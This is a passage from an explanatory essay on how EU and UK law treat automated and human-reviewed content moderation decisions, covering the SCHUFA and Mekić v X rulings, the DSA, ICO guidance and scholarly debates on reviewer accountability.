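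In joint guidance in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which one click by an employee would be enough to escape the rule. As Wagner quotes the guidance, human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the available data. The authorities also warned companies against fabricating human involvement, and told them to record how much there is and at what stage. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the same authorities together, endorsed a revised version in 2018, but the guidance does not bind courts.

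The EU's Court of Justice addressed the same problem in December 2023, when it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, applicants would be unable to get an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to.

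By the same reasoning, a classifier's score might be the real decision even when a reviewer takes the final action. But the Court did not say how much influence "strongly" requires, and the case involved two separate companies. A large platform usually produces the score and controls the review, so the user at least knows whom to ask. The ruling fits better where a small website gets its scores from an outside service, as newspapers did with Perspective API.

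In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider simplification of digital law. The change is partly meant to make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, an article on hiring software, notes that the EU, unlike the United Kingdom, had not yet loosened its rules in that field.

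### A hidden account in Amsterdam

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral student, posted on X about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse images. X's software picked out the Dutch word for child pornography and hid his account from search. Mekić found out from other users. Five days later X reviewed the restriction, decided it was a mistake and lifted it, again without telling him. He sued twice, once under the GDPR and once under the Digital Services Act.

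The Amsterdam district court decided the GDPR case in July 2024 (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). X argued that the restriction was not an automated decision because people had set the detection system's parameters. The court found this irrelevant because nobody had taken part in the decision to restrict this account. Under the ruling, human intervention requires someone who reviews the restriction, has the power to change it and considers all the relevant data.

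The judge also found that the restriction could significantly affect Mekić, who used the account to promote himself professionally. Being linked to child abuse could also have had serious consequences for him if X had reported him to the American organisation that collects such reports. X denied reporting him, and the judge accepted that there was too little evidence that it had.

The court ordered X to explain the automated decision and to hand over Mekić's data from Guano, an internal system that lists in order every action taken on an account. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that X faced a penalty of €4,000 for each day it failed to comply. X released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out, citing trade secrets.

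In April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes itself and rejected most of X's reasons for secrecy. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) says X could still leave out employees' names, as well as the exact times of automated actions, which might show bots how fast its systems respond and so help them exploit this. By that account the appeal was about secrecy, so it seems to have left the lower court's definition of human intervention unchanged. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, the Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament that the ruling took effect immediately but did not reinterpret the right of access.

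A Belgian case shows how much can depend on the penalty. A politician complained that Meta had removed posts, put warnings on his Facebook page and reduced its reach. According to Stolle (2024), in *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META*, the Ghent Court of Appeal found that Meta could show human intervention for only one of these sanctions. But the court held that only the reduced reach affected him significantly, because a politician needs to spread his message.

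Meta could in principle have relied on the need to enforce its contract with users, but it lost on that point because the politician had no way to contest the reduced reach. The removals were also unlawful, because Meta had not properly told users about its automated decisions.

If other courts follow the Ghent court, Article 22 will often not apply when a user loses a single post, whether a person or a program removed it. Whether the review was meaningful would then matter mainly for heavier penalties, or for people who depend on their accounts for work.

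### Rules that apply even when a person decides

The Digital Services Act relies less on the distinction between automated and human-reviewed decisions. Under Article 17, a platform that removes or restricts content for breaking the law or the platform's rules must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must mention any use of automation in finding the content or making the decision. This duty applies even when a person reviews the decision, and the user doesn't have to show that the decision significantly affected them.

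In Mekić's other case, a small-claims judge at the same court found that none of the three messages X said it had sent him met the rule's requirements (Court of Amsterdam, 2024, English translation). X cited the number of posts it handled, but the judge answered that large platforms have more duties of this kind. Mekić had claimed $1.87 for the part of his subscription he could not use. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, believes the judgment was the first on Article 17 and hidden restrictions, and the first to award damages under the Act.

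If a user challenges a removal through the platform's own complaints system, Article 20(6) requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise the decision, and the platform may not decide it by automated means alone. Meta rejected the appeal over the Al-Shifa hospital video without human review, which would break this rule if it happened in the EU today.

The wording could require a qualified person to judge each complaint, or only to oversee a system that proposes the answers. The Act's preamble calls for human review where platforms use automated means, which supports the stricter reading, but a reviewer who confirms the software's answer within seconds could still claim to have reviewed the complaint. Human involvement can therefore be token at the appeal stage too, although staff there must have suitable qualifications.

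### Britain's separate rules

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since changed it. Before that change, the British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance specifically for moderation in February 2024, according to Inside Global Tech's *ICO releases guidance on content moderation and data protection* (2024).

The ICO's *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?*, part of that guidance, advises platforms to assess each stage of their process separately. If a classifier removes every post above a certain score, the decision is solely automated. Removing a link that exactly matches an entry on a list of known child abuse pages is not solely automated, because people have already decided what belongs on the list. Looser matching methods, such as perceptual hashing, are more likely to count as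 automated decisions because the software makes its own prediction.

The ICO's reasoning is narrower than the defence X tried in Amsterdam. X's staff had chosen which words to look for, whereas the people behind the ICO's list had judged the actual pages that the software blocks. This distinction makes sense for child abuse material, where context can't make a page acceptable, but it would work badly for an image such as the Colombian police cartoon. If software removed exact copies of the cartoon, the ICO's reasoning could treat each removal as a human decision, even though nobody had looked at what the other users meant by posting it.

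The ICO also gives an example of a significant effect, in which a creator loses much of their main income when a platform removes their video. If software alone made the decision, the platform must tell the creator so, explain the logic and let them obtain human intervention. If people were meaningfully involved, the ICO says only that platforms "could" tell users about the automation. So the creator may get a fuller explanation from a platform that used no reviewer.

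The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, a test that had previously appeared only in guidance. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

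National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* reports that the Act also lets businesses use fully automated decisions more freely if they provide protections, including the chance to contest a decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as a person's religion or political opinions, which moderation can easily involve.

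The ICO's moderation page has a notice saying that the Act's data protection provisions are now in force, but the text below it still applies the old Article 22. New general guidance was in draft in May 2026, when the ICO (2026) cited evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO had seen this in hiring. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, the ICO talked to 30 employers and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. Platforms with fast review queues may be doing the same.

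### One removal in eight seconds

Suppose an illustrator in Utrecht posts a drawing that quotes a slur to condemn it. She finds most of her clients through her account. A classifier gives the drawing a score of 0.91 for hate speech. A reviewer employed by a contractor sees the drawing, the score and the highlighted word, and confirms the removal after eight seconds. Because this is the illustrator's third violation, software then hides her account from search for a month.

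| Test | Question for the court or regulator | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, significant effect | How badly did the decision affect her? | Hiding the account probably qualifies; removing one drawing may not |
| European guidance | Could the reviewer change the result, and did she consider the relevant data? | She could reject the flag, but did not see the conversation |
| SCHUFA | Did the platform draw strongly on the score? | Depends on how reviewers treat scores in practice |
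| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Did the platform give reasons and mention the automation? | It must, however long the review took |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Did qualified staff supervise the decision on her complaint? | Applies only if she complains |
| British law, if she lived there | Was human involvement meaningful, given the role of profiling? | Unclear, especially as the score concerns a post more than a person |

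None of the rules sets a minimum review time, so the eight seconds do not settle any of these questions. They are still evidence of what the reviewer could have considered. She might have read the caption in that time, but she could hardly have looked through the illustrator's earlier work as well.

The meaning of "relevant data" is also unsettled. A platform might argue that the post and the rule are enough. The illustrator might reply that the exception for condemning hatred depends on her purpose, so the conversation around the drawing is relevant too. If a court agreed with her, many platforms would have to change what reviewers see.

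The heaviest penalty, the search ban, may have had no review. The reviewer confirmed only that the drawing broke a rule, and software counted the violations and hid the account. If a court treats these as separate decisions, as the ICO's advice to assess each stage suggests, the platform could prove that its reviewer was careful and still lose on the search ban. If the court treats them as one decision, the reviewer's click may count as review of a penalty she knew nothing about.

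The illustrator would also need evidence. The Ghent court counted it against Meta that the company could not show human intervention. This helps users, who can't see inside the process. But X may withhold the exact times of automated actions. If a platform gives only the date when software flagged the drawing, the illustrator may never learn that a reviewer confirmed the flag eight seconds after opening it.

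These tests mainly concern a reviewer's influence and ability, so a reviewer who carefully applied a bad rule, such as Meta's listing of "tugeges" as a slur, would pass them all.

### Who should take the blame

The GDPR and the Digital Services Act place their duties on companies, so the illustrator would bring her claim against the platform, not the reviewer. Who deserves the blame is a separate question. Wagner argues that the law too often assumes "binary liability", in which either a person or a machine must be at fault. People and software usually produce a decision together, and blaming the person leaves the software unchanged. In his example of border searches, police officers are personally liable for mistakes, but no framework holds the developers accountable for the system's errors.

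Wagner would extend the rules for full automation to quasi-automation, so that a company could no longer avoid them by adding a reviewer who lacks the time or qualifications to decide. He hopes employers would then give reviewers more time, better training and more authority. Since 2019, the SCHUFA ruling and the British definition have moved the law some way towards his position.

But if a rushed reviewer no longer reduces a platform's duties, the platform can instead drop the reviewer, accept that the decision is automated and offer an appeal. The British Act makes that easier, and Meta is already replacing much of its human review for other reasons. Wagner foresaw that people kept in the loop might matter less once they no longer protected the company. His rule would improve reviewers' jobs only if platforms needed them for something besides legal protection.

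He borrows an alternative to blame from aviation. An EU regulation on reporting safety incidents calls for a "just culture", in which employers do not punish front-line staff for mistakes that are reasonable given their training and experience, but can still punish gross negligence. Similarly, a platform would not mark down a reviewer who confirmed a mistaken flag because she had only eight seconds to decide. She would report the problem, and the company would have to change the queue.

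In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish explains why blame tends to settle on such people anyway. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, but this protects the system and harms the operator. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while a control-room light suggested it had closed. Much of the blame went to the operators who had relied on the light.

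Content reviewers rarely face public blame because users do not know who they are. Even after X lost most of its appeal in court, it did not have to name its employees. Blame is more likely to reach reviewers through their accuracy scores. If an auditor marks the illustrator's removal as wrong, the reviewer's score falls, even though the reviewer did not choose the threshold, hide the conversation or set the quota. The platform can then record a human error and leave the rest of the process unchanged.

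Elish's idea has limits here, because reviewers are sometimes careless or prejudiced, and one who had enough time and information should answer for a bad decision. Wagner similarly argues that people with more agency should accept more liability. On his view, an escalation specialist who spends an afternoon on a post bears more responsibility than a reviewer who has eight seconds.

Ben Green doubts that rules should rely on reviewers at all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and finds two problems. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot supervise the tools as the policies expect. Second, the policies make faulty tools look acceptable, because officials can point to a person who is supposed to catch the errors. Experiments that gave people wrong advice in moderation tasks support the first objection, at least when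 the advice was a single plausible suggestion.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting the tool. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. For a platform, the first requirement could mean testing whether reviewers catch the classifier's mistakes before telling regulators that they do. Public approval is harder to transfer, because requiring it for a private company's moderation software would give public authorities a say in what people may post.

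### One decision or the whole system

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), law professor Evelyn Douek argues that reformers pay too much attention to individual decisions. She says lawmakers imagine moderation as a kind of court that applies rules to one post at a time and allows appeals, so they give users more procedural rights. In her view, these rights produce a show of accountability while design choices and automated removals go unexamined. She proposes that platforms publish annual moderation plans and compliance reports, and that a government agency oversee quality checks and audits. Kate Klonick's reply, *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, sets out Douek's argument and disputes it.

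Klonick agrees that moderation is a system, and that individual appeals often come too late and offer too little. But she objects that researchers, including some whom Douek criticises, had been describing moderation as a system for years. Her first objection to the reforms is that plans and reports can also be done for show. She cites Ethan Bernstein's research in factories, where closer observation led workers to hide what they were doing. Her second is that an agency with the power to enforce an undefined standard of "quality" could become a way for the government to control speech.

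The Colombian police cartoon partly supports each of them. Users won 210 appeals and the image stayed in Meta's bank, as Douek would expect of a process that corrects one post at a time. But Meta removed the image after the Oversight Board took up a single case, so individual complaints can expose a fault in the system if someone has the power to follow up.

There is also a statistical reason to keep individual rights. Suppose a reviewer copies the classifier's verdict on 30% of posts and judges the rest herself with 85% accuracy. Out of 100 wrong flags, she confirms the 30 she copies and about 10 of the 70 she judges herself. So copying accounts for about three in four of the wrong flags she confirms, even though she judges most posts herself.

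An audit of the whole system could fairly conclude that this reviewer usually exercises judgement, even though most users who lost harmless posts would have had no real review. These figures assume that the reviewer copies the machine at random, but the same problem arises whenever copying lets mistakes through. A good average is therefore weak evidence that the illustrator had a proper review, and she still needs a way to challenge the decision in her case.

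### What a platform would have to show

The positions lead to different demands, though they overlap.

| Position | Who should answer | What the platform would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Wagner | The company, and reviewers only as far as they had real control | Proof that reviewers had the time, information and authority to decide |
| Elish | Whoever designed the conditions that led to the mistake | A record of what the reviewer could see and do |
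| Green | The institution that chose the tool | Evidence that human oversight works before relying on it |
| Douek | The company, for the performance of its whole system | Plans, reports and outside audits |
| Klonick | The company, to individual users as well as to the public | Appeals and explanations alongside any wider reforms |

It is easier to prove that a team is really reviewing posts than to prove it of one person. A platform could plant posts with wrong verdicts in its queues, using material on which specialists had already agreed and keeping the decisions from affecting users. If a reviewer rejects 30 of 50 wrong verdicts in a month, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. By pooling results from 100 such reviewers, the platform could estimate the overall rate to within a couple of percentage points. That would answer Green, but a judge deciding the illustrator's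 case would still want to know how her drawing was reviewed.

A record of what the reviewer's screen showed would help establish who answers for a reviewed decision. It could include the verdict, any highlighted words, how much of the conversation was visible and whether the reviewer opened it. Guano already lists the actions X takes on an account, so such a record is plausible. It would also protect the reviewer, who could show that the decisive information was missing.

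These records would increase surveillance of reviewers, whose employers may already track their mouse movements. Bernstein's finding also suggests that reviewers who know very short reviews look bad may leave posts open for longer without reading them. The platform could keep the records for audits and disputes and bar supervisors from using them to set speed targets.

Audits of overrides also need to include the machine verdicts that reviewers upheld, since most of the harm from reviewers copying the machine is there. The auditor should randomly sample both overturned and upheld verdicts, judge the posts without seeing the verdicts, and report the results for each language. An outside auditor would also need access to the posts.

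None of this makes anyone responsible for the categories, because such audits take the rulebook as given. Platforms could make a team responsible for each rule and require it to publish why it added or removed an entry and how often reviewers had objected. For "tugeges", that team would have had to explain why the word stayed on the list for about 18 months.

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights every year. These assessments must cover the risks from their moderation systems, and the platforms must also pay for independent audits. If an assessment finds that a hate speech rule silences the people it is supposed to protect, the Act lets the company decide who on its staff must rewrite the rule.
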